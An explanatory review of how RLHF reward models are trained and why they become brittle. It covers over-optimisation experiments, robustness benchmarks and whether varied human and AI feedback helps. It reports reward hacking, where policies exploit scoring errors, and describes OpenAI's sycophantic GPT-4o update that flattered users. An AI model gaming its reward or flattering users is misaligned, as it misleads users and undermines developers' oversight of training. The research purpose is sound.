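# Diverse Feedback for Reward Models: Whether Varied Human and AI Judgements Make Them Less Brittle

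## How reward models are trained from feedback and why they fail

A reward model is a machine-learning model that takes a prompt and an answer and returns a number meant to track how good a person would judge the answer to be. Developers of language models use reward models because training produces far more answers than people could read and rate. The reward model scores the answers instead, and the developers adjust the language model to produce answers that score highly. This method is called reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF). Liu, Shi and Sun (2026), in *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, credit it with a central role in landmark models such as InstructGPT, OpenAI's 2022 instruction-following model.

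A reward model's scores are a substitute for human judgement, and they can become a very poor one once another model is trained to raise them. One proposed remedy is to train reward models on more varied feedback, which would come from different people and from AI systems, and in forms other than a choice between two answers. Whether this is sensible depends a good deal on how reward models learn to score answers.

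### From pairs of answers to a score

Training a reward model starts with a language model that already writes passable answers. Researchers call this model the policy. For any prompt, it assigns a probability to each possible answer, and developers can sample as many answers from it as they like.

*Learning to summarize from human feedback* (Stiennon, Ouyang and colleagues, 2020) documents an early case in detail. The team wanted a policy that could summarise Reddit posts in fewer than 48 tokens (words or pieces of words). For each post, they gathered summaries from several sources, including the current policy, the initial policy and the original poster, and hired labellers to pick the better summary in each pair. A preference pair consists of a prompt, two answers and a label marking the better one, and the team released nearly 65,000 of them. The labels are noisy. Even the researchers,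 who had written the criteria, agreed with each other only about 73% of the time.

To turn such pairs into a scorer, developers usually take a copy of the language model, remove its final layer and put in a layer that outputs a single number, written r(x, y) for prompt x and answer y. They then have to set the model's parameters (its adjustable internal numbers) so that the scores fit the labels. There is an obvious gap here, since no labeller ever assigned a score to anything. The Bradley–Terry model, a rule for paired comparisons from 1952, bridges it by assuming that the chance of one answer beating another depends only on the difference between their scores:

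$$P(y_1 \succ y_2 \mid x) = \sigma\big(r(x,y_1) - r(x,y_2)\big), \qquad \sigma(z) = \frac{1}{1+e^{-z}}$$

Suppose the reward model gives the first answer a score of 1.2 and the second 0.2. The difference is 1, and σ(1) is about 0.73, so the model predicts about a 73% chance that a labeller will prefer the first answer. Equal scores would give 50%, and a difference of 3 would give about 95%.

Fitting means choosing the parameters that make the observed labels as probable as possible. Writing y_w for the answer the labeller preferred and y_l for the other, training maximises the average log-likelihood over N pairs:

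$$\frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N} \log \sigma\big(r(x_i, y_{w,i}) - r(x_i, y_{l,i})\big)$$

In the example, a labeller who prefers the first answer contributes log 0.73, or −0.31. One who prefers the second contributes log 0.27, or −1.31, and this larger loss pushes the parameters harder towards narrowing the gap between the two answers' scores.

Because the formula uses only differences between scores, the data don't determine where zero lies. Scores of 101.2 and 100.2 imply the same 73%. Labellers only compare answers to the same prompt, so adding 100 to every score on one prompt and subtracting 7 from every score on another wouldn't change the likelihood. A score of 2 on a cooking question and 1 on a legal question is therefore no reason to think the cooking answer is better. Researchers pick a zero by convention, and their choice doesn't affect the ranking of answers to the same prompt. Stiennon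 and colleagues, for example, shifted their scores so that the human-written summaries averaged 0.

### Using the score

The simplest way to use a reward model is best-of-n sampling, which draws n answers from the policy, scores them all and keeps the highest-scoring one. The policy doesn't change, but the selected answers follow a new distribution that favours high scores. The standard measure of this shift is the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence, which is zero when two distributions are identical and grows as they separate. For best-of-n, researchers use the formula log n − (n − 1)/n. Choosing among 16 answers gives a divergence of about 1.8, and choosing among 60,000 gives only about 10, so best-of-n needs a lot of compute to move far from the policy's original distribution.

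Reinforcement learning changes the policy. It writes an answer, the reward model scores it, and an algorithm such as proximal policy optimisation (PPO) nudges the parameters to make high-scoring answers more likely. Repeated thousands of times, this can carry the policy a long way, so developers commonly subtract a penalty for moving away from the model they started with. In the version that Stiennon and colleagues used, the quantity to maximise is

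$$R(x,y) = r(x,y) - \beta \log \frac{\pi(y \mid x)}{\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y \mid x)}$$

where π is the policy in training, π_ref is the starting model, and β sets the strength of the penalty. If the policy has become ten times as likely as the starting model to write a certain answer, the logarithm is 2.3, and with β at 0.1 the answer loses 0.23 points. Averaged over the policy's own answers, the log ratio is the KL divergence, hence the name KL penalty. Stiennon and colleagues gave two reasons for it. It discourages the policy from collapsing onto one kind of answer, and it keeps the answers close to those on which the reward model was trained, where its scores deserve some trust.

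### Brittleness and its causes

A reward model is brittle when its accuracy drops once answers differ from its training data or someone optimises against it. In over-optimisation, also called reward hacking, optimising against the model keeps raising the score while true quality stalls or falls. Distribution shift, incidental features and the selection of errors can each cause these failures. These causes often occur together, but they are different faults, and there is no reason to expect one remedy to fix them all.

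Distribution shift means that the reward model has to score answers unlike any in its training data. It can sometimes still do this well. Stiennon and colleagues tested a reward model trained only on Reddit summaries on news summaries, and it agreed with labellers 66.5% of the time, almost as often as labellers agreed with one another (66.9%). The shift that optimisation produces is worse than a change of topic, because it moves the policy towards answers that the reward model scores highly, whether or not they are good. *Reward Hacking in the Era of Large Models* (Wang, Tian and colleagues, 2026) describes strong optimisation as pushing the policy towards answers of kinds that the evaluator's training data barely covered, where superficial signs of quality can dominate the score.

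Reward models already rely on incidental features on the training data, where this does no visible harm. If longer summaries tend to be better, for example, a model can do well by rewarding length. To test for this, Stiennon and colleagues had labellers make small edits that improved a summary. Their larger reward model scored the improved version higher 82.8% of the time, compared with 84.1% for human evaluators. The gap was wider for improvements that also shortened the summary, at 62.6% compared with 76.4%.

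ChatGPT began to fill its metaphors with goblins and gremlins. OpenAI's *Where the goblins came from* (2026) traces the habit to a reward signal the company had designed to encourage a playful "Nerdy" personality. In 76.2% of the datasets OpenAI audited, the signal tended to score answers with those words above answers to the same problem without them. The company applied the reward only under the Nerdy setting, but during training goblin mentions rose by nearly the same proportion when that setting was off.

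The selection of errors needs neither unfamiliar answers nor a systematic bias. Suppose the score equals true quality plus random noise. Among a thousand answers, the one with the top score is probably good, and it is probably also one on which the noise happened to be favourable. Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022), in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*, work out the size of the effect. With quality X and independent noise Z, both normally distributed with mean zero, an answer that scores s has expected quality

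$$\mathbb{E}[X \mid X+Z=s] = s \cdot \frac{\mathrm{Var}(X)}{\mathrm{Var}(X)+\mathrm{Var}(Z)}$$

When the true reward and the noise have equal variances, half of every apparent gain is real. The real gain still grows as the apparent gain grows, so this kind of noise makes optimisation less effective than it appears but never harmful.

Errors in a reward model lower quality only when they affect answers that optimisation will favour. *Optimal Use of Preferences in Artificial Intelligence Algorithms* (2026) gives a small example with three possible answers. Two are common, at 49% each, with true acceptability of 0.9 and 0.6. The third appears 2% of the time and has an acceptability of only 0.4, but it triggers a spurious component of the reward and gets the highest score. The reward model looks informative on ordinary samples because it ranks the two common answers correctly. Training with a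 KL penalty multiplies each answer's starting probability by exp(r/λ), where r is the answer's score and λ is the penalty strength, so the bad answer overtakes the best one once its score is more than about 3.2λ higher. A strong penalty keeps the bad answer rare, but as the penalty weakens, it comes to make up most of the policy's output.

### The over-optimisation experiments

Stiennon and colleagues had seen this happen with human judges. They trained a series of policies against an early reward model, with varying penalty strengths, and asked labellers to compare the results with the human-written summaries. Light optimisation improved the summaries, but heavier optimisation made them worse, and eventually the reward model's predictions were the opposite of what labellers preferred. Evaluating each policy this way requires a batch of human labels, which makes it hard to measure precisely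 how quality changes with optimisation.

Gao and colleagues avoided the cost of human judgements by using a reward model with 6 billion parameters, which they called the gold model, as the ground truth. It labelled 100,000 pairs of answers, always marking the one it scored higher as preferred. They held back a tenth of these labels for testing and used the rest to train proxy reward models of between 3 million and 3 billion parameters. They then optimised policies against the proxies, by best-of-n and by PPO, and could measure the gold score at every stage at almost no cost.

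The proxy score kept climbing. The gold score rose, levelled off and fell. With d for the square root of the KL divergence from the starting policy, two simple formulas fit the gold score:

$$R_{\text{best-of-}n}(d) = d(\alpha - \beta d), \qquad R_{\mathrm{RL}}(d) = d(\alpha - \beta \log d)$$

The coefficients α and β (unrelated to the penalty strength above) differ between the two methods. For best-of-n, the gain peaks at d = α/(2β) and falls to zero at d = α/β. The team chose the best-of-n formula using data up to n = 1,000, and it held when they then tested it at n = 60,000.

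Gao and colleagues interpret α, the initial rate of gain, as being lowered by selection on noise. They attribute β, and with it the eventual decline, mostly to the proxy's failures outside its training distribution. Their example is a proxy that has learned that longer is better and keeps rewarding length past the point where it helps. The experiment did not isolate these mechanisms, but their interpretation of the fitted coefficients is consistent with the finding that β shrank smoothly as the proxies grew larger.

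More data helped as well, though below about 2,000 comparisons the proxies barely beat chance. Policy size mattered less than one might expect, as policies of 1.2 and 6 billion parameters reached their peak gold scores at almost the same KL divergence. Reinforcement learning needed far more KL than best-of-n for the same effect, so KL is not a reliable way to compare the amount of optimisation across methods. The KL penalty worked much like early stopping and did not raise the gold score attainable at a given KL divergence, although Gao and colleagues warned that this result might depend on their settings.

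They also calculated, but did not test experimentally, what would happen if developers collected fresh labels on the policy's current answers and retrained the reward model k times during policy training. If the coefficients stay the same in each round, the formula predicts an extra gain of βd log k. The fresh labels would offset the part of the loss that β captures, but not the loss from noise.

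The largest reservation about the study is that the gold model is itself an imperfect copy of human judgement, so the curves leave out any gap between what labellers choose and what people want. Gao and colleagues add that reward models may resemble one another, so a proxy could track a gold model more closely than it would a person.

### What later work confirmed and corrected

The same rise and fall also appeared in models from outside OpenAI. *Reward Model Ensembles Help Mitigate Overoptimization* (2023) reproduced it with the open Pythia models and a gold model trained on human preferences, but for best-of-n the effect was hard to see until the experimenters added 25% noise to the labels. *Scalable Ensembling For Mitigating Reward Overoptimisation* (2024) found the same pattern under PPO with the open OPT models, using a 1.3-billion-parameter proxy and a 6.7-billion-parameter gold model.

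The hump does not always appear, however. *Optimizing the Score, Losing Sight of the Task* (2026) cites a 2025 analysis by Khalaf and colleagues, in which true reward under best-of-n and similar methods can rise throughout, rise and then fall, fall at once, or fall and then recover, depending on the conditions. A reward model's errors matter when they line up with the behaviour that optimisation favours. A model that overstates every answer's reward by the same amount does no harm, because it still ranks the answers perfectly.

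Gao and colleagues found no clean rule for the effect of data. Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias (2026), in *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization*, propose one, in which the achievable gain grows roughly as √min(log M, K) for M comparisons and a KL budget of K. Their idealised setting treats the true rewards of different answers as independent draws from a normal distribution with standard deviation σ. A policy within K of its starting point can then gain at most σ√(2K), however accurate the reward information. The number of comparisons also limits the gain. M comparisons involve at most 2M answers, and the labels can only help to find the best of those, so the gain is at most about σ√(2 log 2M), or less when few of the answers suit the prompt at hand. The smaller limit applies, so raising K beyond about log M does not increase the achievable gain.

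They tested this with a 70-billion-parameter gold model, proxies of 0.6 to 4 billion parameters and up to 300,000 comparisons. The predicted dependence on M fit well, although for the smallest proxies a plain logarithm fit about equally well. Either way, the returns are small. Going from 600 comparisons to 300,000 multiplies √log M by only 1.4. Aouad and colleagues have not yet tested the law on human preferences or in actual policy training, and real answers are hardly independent draws. Still, if something like it holds, collecting more of the same comparisons improves robustness only slowly, which makes other kinds of feedback look more interesting.

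Developers cannot rely on the KL penalty to make up for a faulty reward model. *Wasserstein Distributionally Robust Regret Optimization for Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2026) argues that the penalty limits how far the policy can move from its starting model in pursuit of a faulty score but does not correct the score. Some recent large training runs with rule-based rewards have dropped the penalty. It is also hard to know what distance is safe. In *Failure Modes of Maximum Entropy RLHF* (2025), well-tuned training with a KL penalty stayed stable. A variant that did not tie the policy to its starting model drifted without immediate collapse at 1 and 6.9 billion parameters, but at 2.8 billion, similar distances coincided with severe over-optimisation.

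In April 2025 OpenAI released an update to GPT-4o, then a main model in ChatGPT, that flattered users, validated their doubts and encouraged impulsive decisions. The company withdrew it within days. Among other changes, the update had added a reward signal based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) gives the company's early assessment that the changes together weakened the main reward signal, which had been holding sycophancy in check, and that user ratings probably amplified the shift because they can favour agreeable answers. Since several changes were made at once, the problem can't be attributed to the ratings alone. But the ratings were a new source of feedback from a large and varied group of people, and the model got worse. The case leaves open when more varied feedback removes a reward model's failures and when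 it only adds new errors for the policy to exploit.

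## How the brittleness of a reward model is measured

Whether varied feedback makes reward models less brittle depends partly on what researchers count as brittle. They can check how often a reward model ranks labelled answers correctly, or whether the ranking changes when they reword or reformat those answers without changing their quality. They can also optimise against the reward model and track how far its score diverges from an independent one, or fully train a policy and evaluate it. The first two measures take fewer resources, but the last two are closer to what developers care about, so several teams have tested whether the first two predict the last two. They do so fairly well for best-of-n, but much less well for reinforcement learning.

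### Accuracy on labelled answers

Accuracy is the share of preference pairs, held back from training, on which the reward model scores the better answer higher. *RewardBench* (2024) turned this into a public test, with a chosen and a rejected answer for each prompt in chat, reasoning and safety. Leading models soon passed 95%, which made them hard to tell apart.

*RewardBench 2* (Malik, Pyatkin and colleagues, 2025) is a harder successor to RewardBench, with 1,865 prompts in six domains. About 70% of the prompts are previously unreleased questions that people had asked chatbots. In five of the domains, the reward model has to pick the one good answer out of four, so guessing scores 25%.

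The team established which answer was good differently in each domain. For factual questions, they told some models to include subtle errors, and kept an item only if GPT-4o and Anthropic's Claude 3.7 Sonnet agreed on the most accurate answer, which removed about 30% of the items. For precise instructions, such as answering without the letter u, a program checks compliance, and all four answers come from the same model so that general quality doesn't indicate which one complies. For maths, they took the majority answer of strong models as correct and then checked every item by hand. The safety items test whether the reward model favours a refusal when one is appropriate. In the "focus" items, the bad answers are responses to a slightly altered version of the prompt.

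The sixth domain, Ties, has questions with many right answers, such as "Name a colour of the rainbow." Every right answer should score above every wrong one, and the gap between right and wrong answers should exceed the spread among the right ones. A reward model that scored "red" far above "green" could train a policy to answer "red" every time.

In the 2025 results, the best reward model, Skywork-Reward-V2-Llama-3.1-8B, scored 84.1% overall, with 98.4% on focus but only 66.3% on precise instructions. Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro, prompted to act as a judge, scored 79.5%. Later scores on the same benchmark are not always comparable. *Beyond Rubrics* (2026), for example, drops the Ties questions and sets aside 500 others for development, leaving 1,263.

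A high score shows that a reward model can rank the answers in the test. Those answers come from a fixed pool of about twenty models, and a policy under optimisation may soon write answers unlike any of them. Except in Ties, the test doesn't measure how far apart the reward model's scores are. It also counts every mistake equally, whether or not optimisation would favour the wrongly ranked answer.

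### Changes that should not matter

Liu, Yao and colleagues (2024), in *RM-Bench*, point out that when earlier tests took good answers from a strong model and bad ones from a weak model, a reward model could pass by recognising the strong model's style. They therefore used GPT-4o for nearly all the answers, good and bad. In the chat items, the bad answer contains an inserted factual error, and in maths and code it is a failed attempt at the same problem. One pair differs by a single word, with Schrödinger's cat illustrating superposition in the correct answer and entanglement in the wrong one. A reward model scored the correct answer 4.48 and the wrong one 4.47, but it gave a longer version of the wrong answer 4.66.

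Every answer in RM-Bench is written in three styles: concise, detailed plain text, and detailed text with Markdown formatting such as headings and lists. Comparing each of the three good versions with each of the three bad ones gives nine comparisons per prompt. *AdaJudge* (2026) describes a comparison as "easy" when the good answer has the more elaborate style, "normal" when the styles match, and "hard" when the bad answer has the more elaborate style. A reward model that always preferred the more elaborate style, regardless of content, would score 100% on easy comparisons, 50% on normal ones by guessing, and 0% on hard ones.

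The top model of 2024, an earlier one from the Skywork series, scored 89.0%, 74.7% and 46.6% on comparisons of increasing difficulty. On hard comparisons it scored 28.4% in maths and 30.7% in code. Most of the leading models also did better on easy comparisons than on hard ones, but SOLAR-10.7B-Instruct scored 57.5% on easy comparisons and 69.4% on hard ones, apparently because it favoured plainer answers. A high score on hard comparisons can therefore reflect a bias towards plain answers, so the gap between easy and hard scores is a better guide to brittleness.

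Overall scores on RM-Bench have risen modestly since 2024, when the top model averaged 70.1%. *RIGHTDIFF* (Chen, Huang and colleagues, 2026) reports 76.1% for an 8-billion-parameter judge that lists the differences between two answers before choosing one, and 72.5% for GPT-4o. The comparison omits Skywork-Reward-V2, so 76.1% may not be the highest score so far. The main table breaks scores down by subject but not by style, so it is hard to tell how much of the style problem remains.

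RM-Bench varies only length and formatting. *reWordBench* (Wu, Yasunaga and colleagues, 2025) applies 28 kinds of change to the original RewardBench items, none of which should affect which answer is better. Some place the text inside a template, such as ten quotation marks on either side. Others imitate everyday noise, including typing errors, paraphrases, and repeated translation into Spanish and back. A few are adversarial, such as adding the comment "# bad" after each line of correct code and "# good" after each line of faulty code.

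All ten leading reward models in the study lost accuracy when the test items were changed, in many cases falling below chance. In RewardBench's maths pairs, the format gave away the right answer, which always appeared in a LaTeX box, while the wrong one always appeared under an "Answer" heading. Swapping the two formats could reduce accuracy from above 95% to 73%. Among the seven models that output a number directly, the one that ranked first on the original items lost first place under 18 of the 28 changes. Inflated benchmark scores can therefore also put reward models in the wrong order.

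The usual summary of such a test is the drop in accuracy between the original and changed items. This can mislead, because the drop can shrink without the model becoming more accurate on the changed items. A reward model that gave every answer the same score, for example, would show no drop. Wu and colleagues trained a reward model with an extra penalty on the squared difference between its scores for an answer and for a paraphrase of that answer. On the harder chat items, the drop shrank from 16.6 to 8.7 points, partly because accuracy on the original items fell from 70.6% to 66.4% and partly because accuracy on the changed items rose from 54.1% to 57.7%. On the safety items, the drop shrank from 9.2 to 5.8 points even though accuracy on the changed items fell from 75.3% to 73.1%.

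The penalty helped against changes quite unlike paraphrase, which is some evidence that it did more than train the model for the test. *Robust Reward Modeling via Causal Rubrics* (2025) has since used the same transformations to compare other training methods. However, people wrote this list of transformations in advance. Wu and colleagues expect more damage from attacks tailored to a particular reward model, and optimising against that model is in effect such an attack.

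### Watching the score during optimisation

Gao and colleagues' over-optimisation curves avoid this problem, since the answers come from the optimisation itself. But they need an independent score, and in ordinary training nobody has a trusted one for every step.

Miao, Ding and colleagues (2025), in *Information-Theoretic Reward Modeling for Stable RLHF*, propose a warning signal that works without one. They train a reward model to squeeze each answer into a compressed internal representation, a vector z that keeps what predicts the preference label and discards as much else as possible. They then collect the vectors of answers from the starting policy, with mean μ and covariance matrix Σ, and compute for each new answer its squared Mahalanobis distance, which measures how unusual it is relative to that cloud:

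$$D^2(z) = (z-\mu)^{\top}\Sigma^{-1}(z-\mu)$$

If the cloud is roughly normal, D² follows a known distribution (chi-squared), so each answer gets a p-value. The method flags answers with a p-value below a threshold such as 0.01, which would flag about 1% of the starting policy's own answers by chance. A rising share of flagged answers during training suggests reward hacking, and developers can stop training early.

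Miao and colleagues found that hacked answers stood out as outliers across four language models and fifteen datasets. However, they validated outlier detection against another AI judge, GPT-4, which decided which answers counted as hacked. An outlier may also be an unusually good answer. And if a policy exploits the reward model's errors on ordinary answers, as can happen when selection favours answers that score too high by chance, there may be no outliers to flag.

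### Whether accuracy predicts training results

Early evidence on whether benchmark scores predict results after RLHF was discouraging. *How to Evaluate Reward Models for RLHF* (2024) found that among top reward models, higher scores on the original RewardBench were correlated with worse results after RLHF. Liu and colleagues compared RM-Bench scores with the performance of policies that others had trained with PPO, and found a correlation of 0.55 (p = 0.07), versus 0.21 for RewardBench. They call the 0.55 correlation strong in their abstract, but it is based on only four reward models.

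Malik and colleagues ran a much larger study. For best-of-n, they sampled 16 answers per prompt from Tulu 3 8B SFT, an open model, and used each of 113 reward models to select among them on seven benchmarks covering maths, code, facts and instructions. The correlation between a reward model's RewardBench 2 score and the quality of the answers selected with it was 0.87. They deliberately used a fairly weak policy, because stronger ones got so many of their 16 answers right that the choice of reward model made less difference. The 0.87 figure therefore probably overstates how well the benchmark predicts results with today's policies.

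They then used PPO to train the same policy with each of 17 reward models. Before this training, the policy averaged 54.1 on a suite of nine tasks. The table shows five of the runs. Its best-of-16 and PPO columns average scores over different tasks, so scores can only be compared within a column.

| Reward model starts from | Preference data | RewardBench 2 | Best-of-16 | After PPO |
|---|---|---|---|---|
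| Tulu 8B SFT | Tulu and Skywork | 67.9 | 53.8 | 60.4 |
| Tulu 8B SFT | Tulu | 49.8 | 48.0 | 60.2 |
| Tulu 8B SFT | Skywork | 66.7 | 50.0 | 57.0 |
| Llama 8B Instruct | Tulu and Skywork | 72.9 | 56.4 | 54.5 |
| Tulu 8B SFT | Tulu, labels flipped | 6.1 | 20.8 | 38.0 |

Benchmark accuracy identified the very poor reward models, which the team had made by flipping the training labels. Among the better ones, it predicted almost nothing about how well the resulting policy performed. Nine reward models that shared the policy's lineage and training prompts scored from about 50 to 69 on RewardBench 2, yet the policies trained with them all scored between 59.5 and 60.7. The most accurate of the 17 reward models was built on Llama 8B Instruct, which did not share the policy's lineage, and training with it left the policy's score about the same. Changing the strength of the KL penalty did not close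 the gap with the same-lineage reward models. The Llama-based reward models also ranked highly on RM-Bench and the original RewardBench.

For each run, Malik and colleagues report the best checkpoint, meaning the best version of the policy saved at any point in training. This is a sensible way to compare what reward models can achieve, but it leaves out any decline after the peak, which matters a good deal for brittleness. Two reward models could tie at 60 even if performance later held steady with one and collapsed with the other.

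### Accurate scores that teach slowly

Why would an accurate reward model train a policy badly? Razin, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *What Makes a Reward Model a Good Teacher?*, argue that accuracy leaves out how widely the scores vary across the answers the policy is likely to write. For a policy π and prompt x they define the reward variance as

$$\mathrm{Var}_{y\sim\pi(\cdot\mid x)}[r(x,y)] = \tfrac{1}{2}\,\mathbb{E}_{y,y'\sim\pi(\cdot\mid x)}\big[(r(x,y)-r(x,y'))^2\big]$$

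Its effect is easiest to see in a simplified policy with one adjustable number (a logit) per answer. Leaving aside the KL penalty, a training step moves the logit of answer y in proportion to

$$\pi(y\mid x)\,\big(r(x,y)-\bar r\big)$$

where r̄ is the policy's average score on that prompt. Take three equally likely answers with scores of 0.9, 0.5 and 0.1. The best one gets a push of 0.4/3, or about 0.13. If the scores are 0.51, 0.50 and 0.49, the ranking is identical and the push is forty times smaller. Razin and colleagues prove that, for language models generally, the time to reach a given improvement grows at least as fast as the variance to the power −1/3, so a thousandfold cut in variance raises this minimum time tenfold.

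They prove two consequences for the simplified policy. First, training with a perfectly accurate reward model can be arbitrarily slow, while training with one that gets nearly every pair wrong can be fast if it gives a high score to one good answer that the policy already writes sometimes. Second, because the variance depends on the policy, the best reward model for one policy may be poor for another. This could explain why the Llama-based reward models failed to improve the Tulu policy, though that is still conjecture.

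To test the theory, Razin and colleagues used an existing reward model, ArmoRM, as the true reward. They trained five reward models on its labels. The share of training prompts with answers from the policy itself ranged from 0% to 100%, and the rest had answers from other models. They made a sixth reward model by moving ArmoRM's scores closer together without changing their order, which kept its accuracy at 100%. After putting all the scores on a common scale, they used each reward model to train a policy with 2.8 billion parameters.

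The squeezed model improved the policy more slowly than other reward models that ranked only 59% to 66% of the policy's own pairs correctly. After one pass through the data, the gain in true reward had a correlation of 0.83 with reward variance and −0.28 with accuracy on the policy's own answers. The average of variance and accuracy (taken over both kinds of answers) had the strongest correlation, at 0.94. These figures come from only a few reward models, one of them built to demonstrate the effect, and Razin and colleagues say that the correlation with accuracy would not be negative in every set of reward models.

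For a while, some of the trained proxies raised the true reward faster than training on the true reward itself. With longer training, their gains levelled off sooner and could reverse. High variance therefore makes a reward model train a policy faster, but it doesn't make the reward model more accurate. The reward models most prone to hacking had high accuracy on other models' answers, the only kind public benchmarks contain, and low accuracy on the policy's own.

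It is less clear how far the argument applies to group relative policy optimisation (GRPO), a popular training method that divides each answer's reward by the spread of rewards within its group of samples. That division should undo much of the effect of shrinking all rewards by the same factor. Razin and colleagues did run GRPO, but to compare reward models across different policies.

### Circular tests

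Human evaluation is slow, so many studies use a model to evaluate the trained policy. This is circular when the same model, or a closely related one, also supplied the reward. Say a judge's score is Q + B, where Q is true quality and B is the effect of other features, such as length or a confident tone. A reward model trained on the judge's labels learns both. If training the policy then lowers Q by 1 and raises B by 2, the judge's score rises by 1 even though quality has fallen. A judge from the same model family probably has a similar B, so its score would change in a similar way. The evaluation therefore misses the failure it is meant to detect, and harder optimisation can make the result look better.

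Evaluations are often partly circular, with the same model helping to create the training data and judge the results. Wu and colleagues used their paraphrase-trained reward model to choose among 64 answers, and its choices won up to 59% of comparisons with those of a standard reward model. Llama-3-70B-Instruct judged the comparisons and had also written the training paraphrases. It did not supply the quality scores, and the result held after controlling for length, so the evaluation is not fully circular, but human judges would have made the result more convincing. In the experiments of Razin and colleagues, ArmoRM both labels the training pairs and scores the final policy. This is legitimate in a simulation where ArmoRM is the truth by definition, but it provides little evidence of what people would prefer.

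Benchmarks can have the same problem. Claude 3.7 Sonnet helped select the factual items in RewardBench 2 and is also one of the judges evaluated on them. It can't have gained much from this, since it scored only 73.3% on items where it had earlier picked the labelled answer. That score suggests how much a judge's verdict depends on the wording of the request.

Reward models also show a milder form of bias towards their own model family. Malik and colleagues compared how reward models ranked eight language models' answers to 977 prompts, and found that they tended to rank output from their own base model's family somewhat higher than other reward models did. Yang, Fu and colleagues (2026), in *Scaling Large Reasoning Models beyond Human Supervision*, warn of a larger version of this problem, in which policies and evaluators adapt to each other while performance by independent criteria stalls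 or declines. They recommend measuring the policy's ability and the feedback's fidelity separately.

### What a claim about diversity would have to improve

RewardBench 2 includes a small test of varied feedback. Malik and colleagues trained reward models on preference pairs from the Tulu project, on pairs from Skywork, and on both together. The combination gave the best average accuracy for every base model on which they tried all three, and for Qwen 7B Instruct it beat the better single source by nearly nine points. The policies trained with these reward models showed no such gain. Among the nine PPO runs with matching lineage and prompts, policies averaged 60.0 with the three reward models trained on both collections and 60.1 with the six trained on Tulu data alone. The combined set was also larger, so the gain in accuracy can't be credited to variety alone.

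To show convincingly that diverse feedback makes reward models less brittle, a study would need to compare reward models that share a base model and use the same number of labels (or the same budget). Diverse feedback should raise accuracy on answers from the policy under training, not only on a public benchmark. It should also raise accuracy on reworded and restyled answers. A smaller drop in accuracy from the original answers isn't enough, because the model may just have been less accurate on the originals. When researchers optimise a policy against the reward model, the independent score should peak higher or decline later, and they should report it at the end of the run as well as at the best checkpoint. They should also report reward variance, because a reward model with low variance can train the policy slowly and so seem robust if training stops early.

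The trained policy should then do better on a measure that played no part in the reward, such as ratings from people who supplied none of the labels or, where the task allows, an automatic check of the answer. An independent measure matters most when the added variety comes from AI judges, because related models often do the final scoring.

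## Why varied feedback might help, and what must be true for it to do so

Feedback can be made more diverse in different ways, and there is no reason to expect them all to have the same effect. OpenAI added user ratings to GPT-4o's reward, which mainly brought in new people and a new way of giving feedback. Malik and colleagues merged two collections of preference pairs, which mainly brought in new prompts and answers.

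Diverse feedback can mean at least six things. The form can vary, for example between a comparison, a rating out of five and a rewritten answer. The people giving feedback can differ in what they know and what they want. The type of judge can also vary, since an AI judge (a language model asked to compare or score answers) or a verifier (an automatic check, such as a unit test for code) can replace a person. Developers can ask for judgements on several criteria, such as accuracy and tone, instead of one overall verdict. They can collect judgements on a wider range of prompts and answers. Or they can train several reward models on the same feedback and combine their scores, which is called using an ensemble.

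More of one kind of variety doesn't make up for a lack of another. If two hundred labellers from forty countries all compare the same chatbot's answers to cooking questions, the reward model still has no examples of legal advice.

### How errors cancel

Every source of feedback makes mistakes. The usual argument for varied feedback is that if different sources make different mistakes, combining them should preserve what they agree on and cancel most of the rest. A policy trained against the combined score would then have few errors to exploit.

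Even careful labellers often disagree, so few people would dispute that individual judges make mistakes. The argument for varied feedback depends much more on the claim that their mistakes differ. Combining judgements preserves any mistakes the judges share, and the combined score can't show whether they agree because an answer is good or because they all made the same mistake.

The reasoning behind varied feedback goes back to Condorcet's jury theorem of 1785. If voters are each right more often than not, and vote independently, the majority becomes almost certain to be right as their number grows. Kohli (2026), in *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes*, traces the appeal of AI judging panels to this theorem, and the panels also need their judges to vote independently.

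A short calculation shows how much shared error costs. Suppose that n judges score each answer, and that judge i's score is the answer's true quality plus an error e_i. The errors average zero across answers and have variance v, and any two judges' errors have correlation ρ. The variance of the sum of the errors includes n variances of v and n(n − 1) covariances of ρv, so the variance of the average is

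$$\mathrm{Var}\Big(\frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n} e_i\Big)=\frac{nv+n(n-1)\rho v}{n^2}=\frac{v}{n}\,\big[1+(n-1)\rho\big]$$

With independent errors it would be v/n. The panel is therefore as precise as a smaller panel of independent judges, whose size is the effective number:

$$n_{\mathrm{eff}}=\frac{n}{1+(n-1)\rho}$$

Three judges are equivalent to 2.1 independent ones if ρ is 0.2, but only 1.15 if ρ is 0.8. Each added judge helps less than the last, because the effective number can never exceed 1/ρ, which is 5 in the first case and 1.25 in the second. The variance can also be written as ρv + (1 − ρ)v/n. Adding judges shrinks the second term but not the first, which comes from the error they share. Measured correlations between AI judges are high enough for this to matter, and Kohli estimates that one panel of nine is equivalent to about 2.2 independent votes.

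The effective number of judges also affects how much of an apparent gain is real when developers select the highest-scoring answers. In Gao and colleagues' formula for selection on noisy scores, half of the gain is real if the judge's error variance equals the variance of true quality. Averaging three such judges raises the real share to 75% if their errors are independent, 68% if ρ is 0.2, and 54% if ρ is 0.8. With ρ at 0.8, even an unlimited number of judges would raise it only to 56%.

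### Three judges and two bad answers

A bad answer that scores above a good one is a greater danger than random noise, which only weakens optimisation. Suppose three judges all score a good answer correctly at 1. A bad answer has a true value of 0, and two judges score it correctly, but the third overrates it by 2.4 because of its confident tone. A policy trained on the third judge's scores alone would learn to write the bad answer. Averaging all three judges' scores gives the bad answer 2.4/3 = 0.8, which is below the good answer's 1.

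If all three judges overrate another bad answer, also worth 0, by 1.5, its average score is 1.5 and it wins, even though each judge's mistake is smaller than the third judge's was before. It would still win with three hundred judges who shared the mistake. Adding two judges without it to the original three would be enough to reverse the result, because the average would fall to 4.5/5 = 0.9.

Averaging doesn't fully protect against mistakes that only one judge makes, either. If the third judge had overrated the first bad answer by more than 3, that answer would have won. Pooling the judges' comparisons instead of averaging their scores avoids this, because each judge gets one vote per pair however large the error. In the first case, two of the three labels favour the good answer, so the best-fitting Bradley–Terry model scores it log 2, or about 0.69, above the bad one. In the second case,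 all three labels are wrong, so pooling doesn't help.

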